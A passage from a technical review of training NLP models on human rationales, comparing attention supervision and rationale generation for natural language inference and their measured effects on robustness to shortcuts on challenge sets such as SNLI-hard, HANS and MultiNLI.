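The label is a small part of this loss. Suppose a label-first model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.64 and each of the nine rationale tokens (eight words and a full stop) a probability of 0.5. Ignoring the "explanation:" marker, the label contributes 0.45 to the loss and the rationale 6.24, or 93% of the total. Training would then adjust the weights mostly to predict the rationale rather than the label.

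Camburu and colleagues corrected for this with a weight α:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{explanation}}$$

They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gives the label one and a half times the weight of a single rationale token. Ross and colleagues instead added a label-only copy of every training example, so *n* sentence pairs became 2*n* examples. This worked better in their early experiments, and they suspect that models without the copies overfitted to writing rationales. In the dog example, the copy doubles the label's contribution to 0.89, which is only an eighth of the total.

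### When the label comes first

A label-first model generates the label from the sentence pair alone. Ross and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, so nothing the model writes after the label can change it. A user can stop the output after the label without changing accuracy. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that a rationale written after the label can influence the model's predictions only during training.

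The model uses the same weights to produce the label and the rationale, so a training step that makes "swims" more probable in the rationale also changes how the model's layers represent the premise. This may alter p(y|x), for better or worse. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, found signs of such a change in GPT-2 models trained on commonsense questions. They estimated the probability of the correct answer at each layer, using only questions that all the models had answered correctly. For 80% of these questions, the probability was above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards in the model trained with rationales after the labels. The label-only model did not reach that level until layer 44. This doesn't show that training with rationales makes a model more robust, because a model that relies on a shortcut can also settle on an answer at an early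 layer.

If the model that predicts labels shares no weights with the model that writes rationales, training on rationales has no effect on the labels and so cannot make them more robust. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, trained one T5 model to predict e-SNLI labels and another to explain them. The predictor scored 90.8% whether the explainer trained on 10% or 100% of the rationales, because the predictor never trained on any.

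A model can share weights between predicting the label and writing the rationale even if it does not write the label as text. *CLSGen* (2026) adds a small classification layer to a language model that also learns to write explanations. The layer predicts the label from the vector of the last input token, before the rationale begins. Camburu and colleagues used a similar design in 2018, with a recurrent network whose summary of the sentence pair fed both a classifier and a text decoder. Its SNLI accuracy was 84.0% with or without the explanations, so sharing weights does not guarantee an improvement.

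### When the rationale comes first

When the model writes the rationale first, its label depends on that rationale. This can help with problems that take several steps, because the model can work through them in text, but a bad rationale can also produce a wrong label. If the model wrote "Dogs often sleep in beds" about the swimming dog, that sentence would lead it away from the correct label.

Training hides this danger because, under teacher forcing, the model learns to predict the label from a human rationale, which in e-SNLI almost always reveals the label. A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained on the explanations alone got 96.8% of the test labels right. At test time, the model has to rely on its own, weaker rationales. Jang and Lukasiewicz measured the effect of this mismatch in a pipeline where one model writes a rationale and a second uses it to predict the label. The pipeline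 scored 89.2% when the second model was trained on human rationales and 90.3% when it was trained on the first model's rationales, which resemble what it receives at test time.

Several experiments have changed only whether the rationale comes before or after the label. Wadhwa and colleagues found that training with the label first gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations of three small models and three question sets. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to predict dementia from health records. They measured how well the models ranked people who later developed dementia above those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training on labels alone gave 0.78 and 0.77. Adding rationales before the label lowered these scores to 0.74 and 0.68, while adding the same text after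 the label raised them to 0.81 and 0.79. This may be because another language model wrote the rationales knowing the outcome, but the trained models had to write such rationales without knowing it.

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to NLI, with a photo in place of the premise. After fine-tuning, both of their models scored 1 to 5 points higher on all three labels when they answered before writing the rationale. But before fine-tuning, one model was far better at recognising contradictions when it wrote the rationale first (79.2 against 52.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall). The advantage of label-first training may therefore not apply to models that reason without having trained on human rationales. None of these comparisons tested reliance on shortcuts, so they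 measure the accuracy of the two orders but not their robustness.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, doubt that a model reasons before choosing a label just because it writes the rationale first. To explain the correct label, a model must already have inferred it, and explanations for different labels tend to have different forms. In "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", the word "cannot" makes contradiction almost certain to be the predicted label. If the model wrote "cannot" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping", that shortcut has already determined the label, and the final step only copies it from the explanation.

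### Pipelines for models that cannot write

BERT cannot write a rationale by itself because it predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. When a model writes new text, the words to the right do not exist yet, and BERT has no built-in way to determine how many words should follow. Researchers who want a masked language model like BERT to use written rationales therefore pair it with a second model that writes them.

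NILE fine-tunes three copies of GPT-2, one for each label, with a loss on the explanation tokens only. For a new sentence pair, each copy writes an explanation supporting its own label. A RoBERTa classifier then takes the pair and the three explanations as input and scores the labels. Kumar and Talukdar wanted to be able to test whether the classifier uses the explanations, which they can do by altering one and checking whether the scores change.

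They also saw that the classifier could recognise from an explanation's wording that it supports entailment, then judge the sentence pair without using the explanation's content. To discourage this, they added training examples that match each sentence pair with explanations of the right form taken from other pairs, which the classifier had to score lower than the correct explanation.

Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, begin with highlights because one label can have several valid reasons. If a man stands on a motorbike and the hypothesis is "A man sitting in a car", one explanation is that he cannot be both standing and sitting, and another is that a motorbike is not a car. Their pipeline has four steps:

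1. A RoBERTa model highlights words in the hypothesis, once for each possible label.
2. GPT-2 writes an explanation for each set of highlights, without being told the label.
3. A second RoBERTa model selects the most plausible explanation.
4. A third RoBERTa model reads the sentence pair and the selected explanation and predicts the label.

The selection step is meant to filter out explanations such as "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument", which GPT-2 can produce when it generates an explanation for a wrong label. But the selector is an ordinary NLI classifier that predicts a label from the sentence pair and picks the explanation written for that label. Its probabilities also serve as the training target for the final model. Any shortcut the selector has learned can therefore affect both the final model's input explanation and its predictions. This is a plausible reason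 why Stacey and colleagues' rebuilt version of LIREx gained accuracy on SNLI but lost it on MultiNLI.

A stricter kind of pipeline gives the second model only the rationale, which works only if the rationale contains everything needed to predict the label. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested that assumption with human rationales. On e-SNLI, adding the sentence pair to the rationale raised accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.7%, because workers had to write explanations that made sense on their own. On one set of commonsense questions, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8%. Even in NLI, a rationale can fit more than one label. Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" can explain both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in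 the park".

### Selecting words instead of writing them

A rationalise-then-predict model lies between attention supervision and text generation. Its rationale is an output, but it consists of words from the input, and the classifier receives nothing else. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design without using any human rationales, training the model to select short, coherent pieces of text that were enough to predict the label. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, write its two parts as

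$$z = R(x), \qquad \hat{y} = C(z \odot x)$$

The rationaliser *R* gives each word a 1 or a 0, the product $z \odot x$ keeps the words with a 1, and the predictor *C* classifies the example from those words. In the swimming dog example, a good rationaliser might keep "dog", "swims", "dog" and "sleeping". The choice between 1 and 0 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation of it, and *R* and *C* are trained together on the label loss. Where human highlights exist, a second loss can train *R* to match them more closely.

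This limits the classifier much more strictly than attention supervision does, because with attention supervision a word can still affect BERT's label even if it gets no attention in the last layer. In the models Chen and colleagues tested, the predictor has its own encoder and never receives the excluded words. If someone adds "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review and the rationaliser drops the sentence, it cannot mislead the predictor. In their experiments, the rationaliser protected the predictor in this way only some of the time.

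It is less suited to NLI, where the shortcut is often one of the words that matter, so it stays in the selection. The selection can also reveal the label. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) argues that the rationaliser can make even trivial text predictive. For example, if it selects full stops mostly for contradictions, the predictor learns to predict contradiction from a full stop, and further training can strengthen this pattern. Human highlights from e-SNLI would create a similar problem. Since workers could not highlight the premise of a neutral pair, a predictor trained on their highlights could recognise neutral pairs by the empty premise.

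### Why writing rationales might make a model more robust

Ludan and colleagues expect that having to generate an explanation will draw a model's attention to features people find relevant and away from shortcuts. For written rationales, this argument needs four premises:

- Shortcuts alone are not enough to write a correct rationale.
- Training produces correct rationales rather than ones that merely sound right.
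- The label depends on the same information as the rationale.
- The model continues to use that information on data where the shortcut fails.

Camburu and colleagues' hypothesis-only experiment supports the assumption that shortcuts are not enough. But the loss scores each token separately, so it penalizes a partly wrong rationale less than a human judge would. From the hypothesis alone, a model could plausibly guess all of "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims" except "swims", which has to come from the premise. The model can therefore lower its loss on the other tokens while still relying on the shortcut.

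Early models also often failed to write correct rationales. When Camburu and colleagues checked 100 test pairs by hand, their label-first network had predicted 80 labels correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 pairs were correct. Their best rationale-first network wrote correct explanations for 64% of the 100 pairs. T5 is much better at generating text. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the correct label from 90.5% of its e-SNLI rationales. This shows only that the rationales indicate the right label, not that their reasons are sound.

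The link between rationale and label is the weakest point of the label-first design. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a large model could learn to label and explain well without using the same information for each. *WT5?!* (2020), which introduced a T5 model that outputs labels with explanations, also warns that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. The rationale-first design links the two more tightly, but errors in the rationale can then lead to errors in the label. This may make labels worse on unfamiliar data, where the model's rationales are likely to be worse.

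### How the two approaches compare

Attention supervision and label-first training both add a second loss without changing the label loss, so a model can in principle minimize the new loss and still use the shortcut to predict the label. Attention supervision acts directly on how [CLS] gathers information for the classifier, but it only specifies which words should matter. In label-first training, the generation loss is applied at the output and reaches every layer. It covers how the words relate to each other, but affects the label only indirectly.

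| Method | Where the rationale enters | Form of rationale | Extra training cost | Extra cost at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention supervision | Attention weights | Highlights, or free text matched to input words | One loss term, plus a search for heads and λ | None |
| Label-first generation | Output after the label | Free text | Longer targets, sometimes twice the examples | None if the output stops at the label |
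| Rationale-first generation | Output before the label | Free text | Longer targets | Writing a rationale for every pair |
| Written-rationale pipeline | Input to the classifier | Free text, and highlights in LIREx | Two to four models | Running all the models |
| Rationalise-then-predict | Choice of words the classifier receives | Highlights, if any | Two encoders | Running both encoders |

Models that write rationales can need far more parameters and computation than models with supervised attention. Supervising BERT's existing attention leaves it at 109 million parameters, while the version of LIREx that Stacey and colleagues built from BERT models and GPT-2 has 453 million. NILE's three GPT-2 models and one RoBERTa total about 1.2 billion, and NILE has to generate three explanations before it can label each pair. A rationale-first model avoids the extra networks, but in the swimming dog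 example it still has to generate nine tokens of explanation before the label.

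## Attention supervision on challenge sets

Supervising BERT's attention with human rationales makes it slightly more accurate on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MultiNLI, and perhaps on HANS, but not on ANLI. The best evidence comes from Stacey and colleagues, who trained on all 550,152 SNLI pairs and repeated the training with 25 random seeds. Smaller studies, some of which use rationales in other ways, have found effects on NLI ranging from large gains to clear losses.

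### The main experiment

Stacey and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a version that had three supervised heads in its last layer. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 runs. Its last column divides each gain by the baseline's error rate. For example, ordinary BERT mislabels 10.23% of the SNLI pairs, so a gain of 0.40 points removes 3.9% of its errors.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Supervised BERT | Gain | Errors removed |
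|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 | 3.8% |
| MultiNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 | 3.3% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 | −0.6% |

These are small effects. On a test set of about 10,000 pairs, 0.40 points is about 40 pairs.

Most of the gains are also statistically significant. Stacey and colleagues used a two-tailed t-test to compare the runs on the six datasets in the table and the SNLI development set. Running seven tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.007. The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and both parts of MultiNLI are significant at the stricter threshold, and the p-values for the SNLI test set and SNLI-hard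 are below 10⁻⁸. The gain on HANS is significant only at the uncorrected threshold. It is the largest gain in points but also the least certain, because HANS scores vary so much between runs. The drop on ANLI is not significant, and both models score below chance there.

The p-values account for variation between training runs on a fixed set of test pairs. Lucky seeds are therefore very unlikely to explain the gains, but the p-values do not measure how much the gains would change with a new sample of pairs.

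The variant with an extra attention layer on top of BERT gained less on every test where supervision helped: 0.32 points on SNLI, 0.60 on SNLI-hard, 0.82 on matched MultiNLI, 0.51 on mismatched MultiNLI, and 1.02 on HANS. The gains on mismatched MultiNLI and HANS do not pass the corrected threshold for significance.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A challenge set can refute a claim of robustness. Here, the results on SNLI-hard and MultiNLI rule out the explanation that supervision only helped BERT fit SNLI, which would have been the obvious one if accuracy had risen on SNLI alone.

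However, a model could score higher for several reasons. It may rely less on a shortcut, it may have become better at the task in general, or the extra loss term may have kept it from overfitting. Stacey and colleagues argue against reduced overfitting as the explanation because shuffling the attention targets lowered accuracy. Choosing between the other two requires looking at where the scores improved.

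The most relevant test is SNLI-hard, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Supervision removes about the same share of BERT's errors on SNLI-hard as on the whole test set, although Stacey and colleagues conclude that rationales help most on the hardest examples. They base this on the gain in accuracy, which is about twice as large on SNLI-hard, but BERT's error rate is also about twice as high there.

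SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the test set, so the two published accuracies imply that accuracy on the other two thirds, the easy pairs, rose from about 94.9% to 95.1%. Errors on these pairs again fell by about 4%. The gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed only from about 15.5 to 15.0 points.

A classifier that only stopped using cues in the hypothesis would gain accuracy on the hard pairs and probably lose some on the easy ones, where the cues give the right answer. BERT instead improved by the same proportion on both. A small general improvement at the task would produce much the same pattern, but so could less reliance on shortcuts, if BERT had also learned to compare the two sentences more carefully.

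On HANS, if BERT labels every entailment item correctly both with and without supervision, then supervision raised its accuracy on the non-entailment items, which are designed to make it fail, only from about 14% to 17%.

SNLI pairs with edited premises would test more directly whether supervision makes BERT use the premise, but Stacey and colleagues did not include them.

### A stronger model, other rationales and averaged heads

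The 409-million-parameter version of DeBERTa that Stacey and colleagues used scores 92.59% on SNLI without supervision and 92.69% with it. The improvement is statistically significant, and the supervised score was a record for SNLI at the time. Supervision removes 1.3% of DeBERTa's errors, a third of the share it removes for BERT, so DeBERTa's smaller gain is not explained only by its having fewer errors to remove. This result is on SNLI itself, so it does not show whether supervision makes DeBERTa more robust.

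The form of the rationale made little difference. With five seeds each, accuracy on the SNLI development set was:

| Source of the attention target | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.89 | |
| Free text | 90.35 | +0.46 |
| Highlights | 90.41 | +0.52 |
| Both | 90.46 | +0.57 |

The differences between the three kinds of target are too small to rank them with confidence. With 25 seeds instead of these five, ordinary BERT's average on the same data was 0.16 points higher, at 90.05, and the gain from using both sources fell from 0.57 to 0.40. The table does show that free text works nearly as well as highlights, despite the crude word matching.

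Stacey and colleagues also adapted to NLI the method of Pruthi and colleagues, which averages the attention heads and uses a KL divergence loss. Over the same 25 seeds, it gained 0.22 points on SNLI, 0.54 on SNLI-hard and 0.87 on MultiNLI, all significant. Supervising three selected heads gained 0.88 on MultiNLI, so searching for the best heads helped on SNLI but not on transfer to MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is more convincing because it does not depend on one particular loss or choice of heads.

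### A smaller experiment with larger gains

Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird, a BERT-like model for long inputs, on e-SNLI with six losses. They supervised either the attention in the last layer or the input-times-gradient scores. The table shows the range of scores across the six losses, with each score averaged over three runs. The e-SNLI and MultiNLI columns show F1 averaged over the three labels.

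| Supervision | e-SNLI | MultiNLI | Contrast accuracy | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 76.0–77.4 | 48.6–51.3 | 50.6–56.4 | 16.7–19.3 |
| Input times gradient | 73.7–79.1 | 46.6–55.3 | 45.1–52.8 | 14.9–17.5 |

Attention supervision raised the MultiNLI score by 2 to 5 points, several times the gain Stacey and colleagues found. But the BigBird baseline is weak. BERT trained on the same corpus gets about 90% of SNLI and 72% of MultiNLI right, so BigBird had many more errors to correct than BERT. The baseline was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points across its three runs on MultiNLI. Even the largest gain from attention supervision, 5.1 points, could be due to chance, since the one-sided Welch t-test that Joshi and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.08 when applied to their published averages. Supervising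 input times gradient with the best loss function produced a larger gain of 9.1 points, which is significant at the 0.05 level.

The last two columns come from contrast sets, which contain test items altered to change their meaning, for example by turning "one dog" into "three dogs". Contrast accuracy is the share of altered items the model gets right. Consistency is the share of original items for which the model gets the original and every altered version right. Attention supervision raised contrast accuracy by 7 to 13 points, but consistency changed by between −0.1 and +2.5 points.

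Consistency matters more for robustness than contrast accuracy, because a model that tracks how the premise and hypothesis relate should get the original and all its altered versions right. With supervision, these models got more of the altered items right, but their chance of getting a whole group right barely changed. Contrast accuracy alone would therefore overstate how much supervision improved the model's sensitivity to meaning.

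Joshi and colleagues also ran template-based tests of single skills. Results for attention supervision were mixed and depended on the loss. One NLI test negates the premise. In their detailed figures for input times gradient, the unsupervised model failed this test 99.9% of the time, and the supervised models still failed it between 91.7% and 99.9% of the time.

### Where highlights did not help

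Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, found no overall benefit from feature feedback on NLI. Their main method uses a shared encoder to label each example and tag each word as highlighted or not, rather than supervising attention. They trained on 6,318 e-SNLI pairs, all entailments or contradictions, and tested BERT and ELECTRA, a later model pretrained to detect replaced words. The table gives average F1 over five runs.

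| Test set | BERT, labels only | BERT, with highlights | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 88.7 | 89.8 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| CAD, edited premise | 62.9 | 66.6 | 80.8 | 78.0 |
| CAD, edited hypothesis | 76.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | 69.7 | 68.1 | 86.5 | 81.9 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 71.5 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 |

BERT gained 3 to 4 points on the edited pairs, which are the better test of shortcuts, but lost about 2 on MultiNLI. The gain on edited premises was not significant here, but it was when the researchers trained on 4,500 pairs (63.7 to 66.8). This is weak evidence that highlights can make BERT use the premise more. ELECTRA, which was much more accurate to begin with, got worse on all five tests and lost more than 4 points on MultiNLI. A second method, which gives the final classifier only the extracted words, did even worse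 on e-SNLI, at 77.7 for BERT and 85.4 for ELECTRA.

On sentiment analysis, the same methods often helped a great deal on data from new sources. After training on 1,200 film reviews, ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 79.0% to 84.6% with tagging and to 94.7% with extraction. Joshi and colleagues found smaller gains with supervised attention. Their models, trained on short film-review snippets, improved by 5 to 7 points on full-length reviews and about 2 on Yelp, but barely changed on the snippets.

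Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because a word like "amazing" signals a positive review almost anywhere, whereas few words signal entailment in general. In their sentiment data, annotators highlighted 21% of the vocabulary at least once, compared with 80% in the NLI data. This difference is probably partly because annotators mark a much larger share of the words in a short sentence pair than in a long review, but the argument is still sound. A list of important words nearly solves sentiment analysis, and Joshi and colleagues found that marking words from a general sentiment lexicon worked about as well as marking the words annotators had highlighted in each text. In NLI, the label depends on how the words in one sentence relate to those in the other, which highlights do not show.

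Highlights may even strengthen word overlap as a shortcut, which HANS is designed to expose. Katakkar and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words the premise and hypothesis share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. The average was 0.25 for entailments and 0.16 for contradictions over all words, and 0.30 and 0.09 over highlighted words only. Overlap is therefore a better guide to the label for a model that concentrates on highlighted words. Attention supervision carries the same risk, although Stacey and colleagues found a small gain on HANS, which suggests that the risk did not do BERT much harm.

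Katakkar and colleagues note that their NLI results conflict with those of Stacey and colleagues and suggest the modelling method as a possible reason. The experiments also differ in the number of labels and runs, and the amount of training data differs by a factor of nearly 90. The conflict is mild for BERT, because its MultiNLI scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, which is enough to hide a gain of 0.9. ELECTRA's scores fell too far for this variation to explain.

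### A comparison across tasks and models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares attention supervision on six datasets, including the full e-SNLI, with three runs for each setup. It covers BERT, its successor ModernBERT and two small decoder-only models, Pythia and GPT-Neo. It reports the supervised model's F1 divided by the unsupervised model's, so 1.00 means no change.

| Model | e-SNLI ratio | 95% interval |
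|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.00 | 0.995–1.012 |
| Pythia | 1.00 | 0.998–1.006 |
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 0.970–0.991 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 | 0.990–0.996 |

The BERT result is compatible with the main experiment, since a rise from 89.77 to 90.17 is a ratio of 1.004, well inside the interval. Three runs are too few to detect an effect that small. ModernBERT and GPT-Neo did slightly worse with supervision. The study supervised the last layer without tuning λ or selecting heads, so a better setup might have avoided these losses. It tested NLI only on e-SNLI, so it did not measure whether supervision improves transfer or performance on challenge sets.

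On other tasks, the effect also depends heavily on the model. One task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic, such as the minimum wage. When the test topics differed from the training topics, supervision raised BERT's F1 by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, nearly matching its score on familiar topics. The other three models got 3% to 7% worse on the same test. On one version of a hate-speech dataset, ModernBERT improved by 22% and BERT by 1%. Results for BERT therefore don't reliably predict how supervision will affect another model, even one of similar size and design.

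### How the gain depends on the amount of training data

On sentiment analysis, the gain from supervising attention usually shrinks as training data grows, as Pruthi and colleagues found. Herrewijnen and colleagues trained models on as few as 100 examples for sentiment, hate-speech and stance classification. The gains were largest with 100 or 200 examples, both on data from the same source as the training data and on data from other sources. The table gives BERT's F1 on two sets of film reviews from the same source as the training data, with squared-error supervision and three runs per setup.

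| Training examples | Full reviews, unsupervised | Full reviews, supervised | Snippets, unsupervised | Snippets, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| All (1,472 or 6,541) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Some of these gains have little to do with robustness. With two balanced labels, a model that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of 0.33. The unsupervised model trained on 200 snippets scored 0.37, so it had barely learned the task. The 50-point gain mostly means that the supervised model did learn it. Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a learning rate separately for each setup, with 20 trials, and an unlucky search could produce a baseline this weak.

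Supervision helped on data from other sources for every training set except the hate-speech one. Among the sentiment models, DeBERTa trained on all the full reviews was also an exception, doing worse with supervision than without it. Supervision with randomly chosen words often produced similar gains.

The number of rationales can also vary separately from the number of labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues tested this on sentiment, supervising input times gradient rather than attention. They kept all the labels but used rationales for only some of the snippets, chosen at random. Accuracy on full-length reviews was:

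- 89.8% with no rationales
- 92.4% with rationales for 5% of the snippets
- 86.2% with 15%
- 89.8% with 50%
- 95.5% with all of them

Accuracy did not rise with the number of rationales, although it should have if the model were steadily learning from people which words matter. With three runs per setting, this could be due to chance.

In a related test, Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled snippets and compared ways of using more annotation time. Thirty minutes of highlighting improved accuracy on new sources about as much as 24 hours of labelling new snippets. By their estimates, annotators can highlight 16 snippets in 30 minutes and label 615 in 24 hours. Because 16 snippets can contain only a small part of the vocabulary of sentiment, it is again doubtful that the model improved by learning which words people find important.

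None of these experiments varied the size of an NLI training set while supervising attention. The nearest evidence comes from Katakkar and colleagues, who trained their tagging model on between 1,500 and 6,318 e-SNLI pairs. Less data did not make the highlights more useful. With 1,500 pairs, BERT's F1 on matched MultiNLI fell from 63.7 to 60.8 when it also learned to tag highlighted words, and ELECTRA's fell from 82.8 to 77.0. BERT's gains on edited hypotheses appeared only with the larger training sets, the opposite of the pattern for sentiment.

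## Rationale generation on challenge sets

Learning to write rationales has made some models one or two points more accurate on NLI challenge sets when they had only about a thousand labelled training pairs. With more training data, it has often made them slightly less accurate. Most of this evidence comes from Ross and colleagues, who trained six models on up to 100,000 SNLI pairs. Earlier systems trained on all of e-SNLI gained nothing on new data, and some lost several points.

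### Early systems trained on all of e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues took the network they had trained to label and explain SNLI pairs and tested it, without further training, on MultiNLI and SICK-E, an older NLI test set. Over five runs, it averaged 57.2% accuracy on MultiNLI and 53.5% on SICK-E, compared with 57.0% and 53.3% for the same network without rationales. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Another network, which learned to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of an explanation, scored 55.4% on MultiNLI, so having to generate text can itself lower accuracy.

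The network's explanations transferred much worse than its labels. The researchers graded the first 100 explanations on each test set. Among the pairs the network labeled correctly, about 35% had a correct explanation on SNLI, 31% on SICK-E and 2% on MultiNLI, where most explanations were nonsense or off-topic. The network still labeled more than half of the MultiNLI pairs correctly, which suggests that its labels did not depend on the same information as its explanations.

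Kumar and Talukdar tested several versions of NILE, the pipeline in which GPT-2 models write one explanation for each possible label and a RoBERTa classifier then picks a label. The versions differ in how much the classifier depends on the explanations. The table gives accuracy after training on SNLI, with a range where there are several variants.

| What the classifier receives | SNLI test | MultiNLI matched |
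|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair only | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Pair and all three explanations, joined into one text | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Pair with each explanation, scored separately | 90.9–91.1 | 74.8–75.7 |
| The same, after extra training on mismatched explanations | 90.7–90.9 | 72.9 |
| Three explanations without the pair | 84.1–88.1 | 55.0–61.3 |

The extra training in the fourth row is meant to make the classifier check whether an explanation fits the sentence pair, and it worked. When the researchers swapped in explanations from other pairs with the same label, the accuracy of one classifier with this training fell from 91.3% to 35.3% on the SNLI development set. The accuracy of its counterpart without the extra training fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%.

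Adding the explanations to the pair lowers accuracy by less than a point on SNLI but by 2 to 6 points on MultiNLI, where the loss grows as the classifier depends more on the explanations. A likely reason is that the explanations are wrong more often on unfamiliar text, which lowers the accuracy of a classifier that depends on them. When a separate classifier predicted the label and the matching GPT-2 model generated the explanation, annotators judged 81% of the explanations correct on SNLI but only 48% on MultiNLI.

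Neither group used SNLI-hard, HANS or CAD, so these results are about transfer to new data more than about shortcuts.

### Six models and six amounts of data

Ross and colleagues directly tested models' reliance on shortcuts. They used base and large versions of BART and T5, and medium and large versions of GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. For T5, they chose a version that had not been trained on SNLI, because the standard release had been trained on all of it. They trained each model on 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 SNLI pairs, either with labels only or with the label followed by the e-SNLI explanation, and repeated each setup with five random seeds. Including a second task, commonsense question answering, they trained more than 700 models.

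BART-large improved the most consistently. The table shows its average accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs, with the standard error of each change. The last column is the change divided by the label-only model's error rate.

| Test set | Labels only | With rationales | Change | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 84.62 | 85.67 | +1.05 ± 0.21 | 6.8% |
| SNLI-hard | 73.68 | 75.24 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | 5.9% |
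| CAD | 71.20 | 72.95 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | 6.1% |
| HANS | 50.18 | 50.62 | +0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.9% |
| TEST-HARD | 73.82 | 75.86 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | 7.8% |

The model clearly improves on SNLI-hard and CAD, but its error rate falls by about the same proportion there as on the ordinary test set. As with supervised attention in BERT, the model may simply have become slightly better at the task in general.

The gap between TEST-EASY and TEST-HARD is a more direct measure of reliance on shortcuts. Rationales narrowed BART-large's gap from 14.7 to 12.7 points. Accuracy on the easy pairs stayed at 88.5%, so the whole change came from the hard pairs, as expected if the model relied less on shortcuts. But the change amounts to only about 7 of the 333 pairs in TEST-HARD, and its standard error is 1.9 points, almost as large as the change itself.

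The results for three other models trained on 1,000 pairs were less consistent. GPT-2 medium had larger average gains than BART-large on the SNLI test set, HANS and TEST-HARD, but they varied more between runs:

| Change with rationales | BART-base | GPT-2 medium | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | +0.21 ± 0.18 | +1.12 ± 0.66 | +0.26 ± 0.21 |
| SNLI-hard | −0.18 ± 0.38 | +0.59 ± 1.07 | −0.10 ± 0.40 |
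| CAD | +1.04 ± 0.63 | +0.80 ± 0.73 | +0.62 ± 0.48 |
| HANS | +0.96 ± 0.62 | +1.42 ± 0.27 | −1.13 ± 0.17 |
| TEST-HARD | +1.41 ± 0.46 | +3.61 ± 2.16 | −0.42 ± 1.11 |
| Gap between easy and hard | −2.73 ± 1.65 | −3.94 ± 3.97 | +2.06 ± 2.33 |

T5-large and BART-large are almost equally accurate on SNLI without rationales (84.0% and 84.6%), but only BART-large clearly benefited from them, so a model's initial accuracy on the task does not explain whether it benefits. Ross and colleagues suspect that pretraining matters, because their T5 models were pretrained both to fill in missing text and to continue text, while BART was pretrained only to fill in missing text and GPT-2 only to continue text. They don't know why this would change the effect of rationales.

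#### What happened with more data

With more training data, the gains shrank or reversed. BART-base and both GPT-2 models became less accurate on SNLI-hard and TEST-HARD than their label-only counterparts, and their gap between easy and hard pairs widened. BART-base also lost accuracy on HANS. BART-large did not show this decline. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with every amount of training data, although rationales narrowed T5-large's gap between easy and hard pairs when it was trained on 5,000 or more examples.

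One plausible reason for the reversal is that an explanation carries much more information than one of three labels, which helps when there are few examples. With 100,000 labels, the model can learn the task without explanations, but most of the training loss still comes from predicting their words. Ross and colleagues did not test this.

Within a family, larger models generally did better. Rationales helped BART-large more than BART-base and GPT-2 large more than GPT-2 medium (except with 2,500 pairs), and they usually harmed T5-large less than T5-base. Size made no noticeable difference across families, so a larger T5 could do worse than a smaller BART.

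Ross and colleagues counted a change as an improvement or a decline if it was larger than one standard error. With five runs, chance alone produces a change that large more than a third of the time. They report 216 changes for NLI (six measures for six models and six amounts of data), so about 80 could pass this threshold even if rationales had no effect. Patterns that repeat across settings, such as T5's losses on HANS in all 12 combinations of model and data size, are more convincing than any single result.

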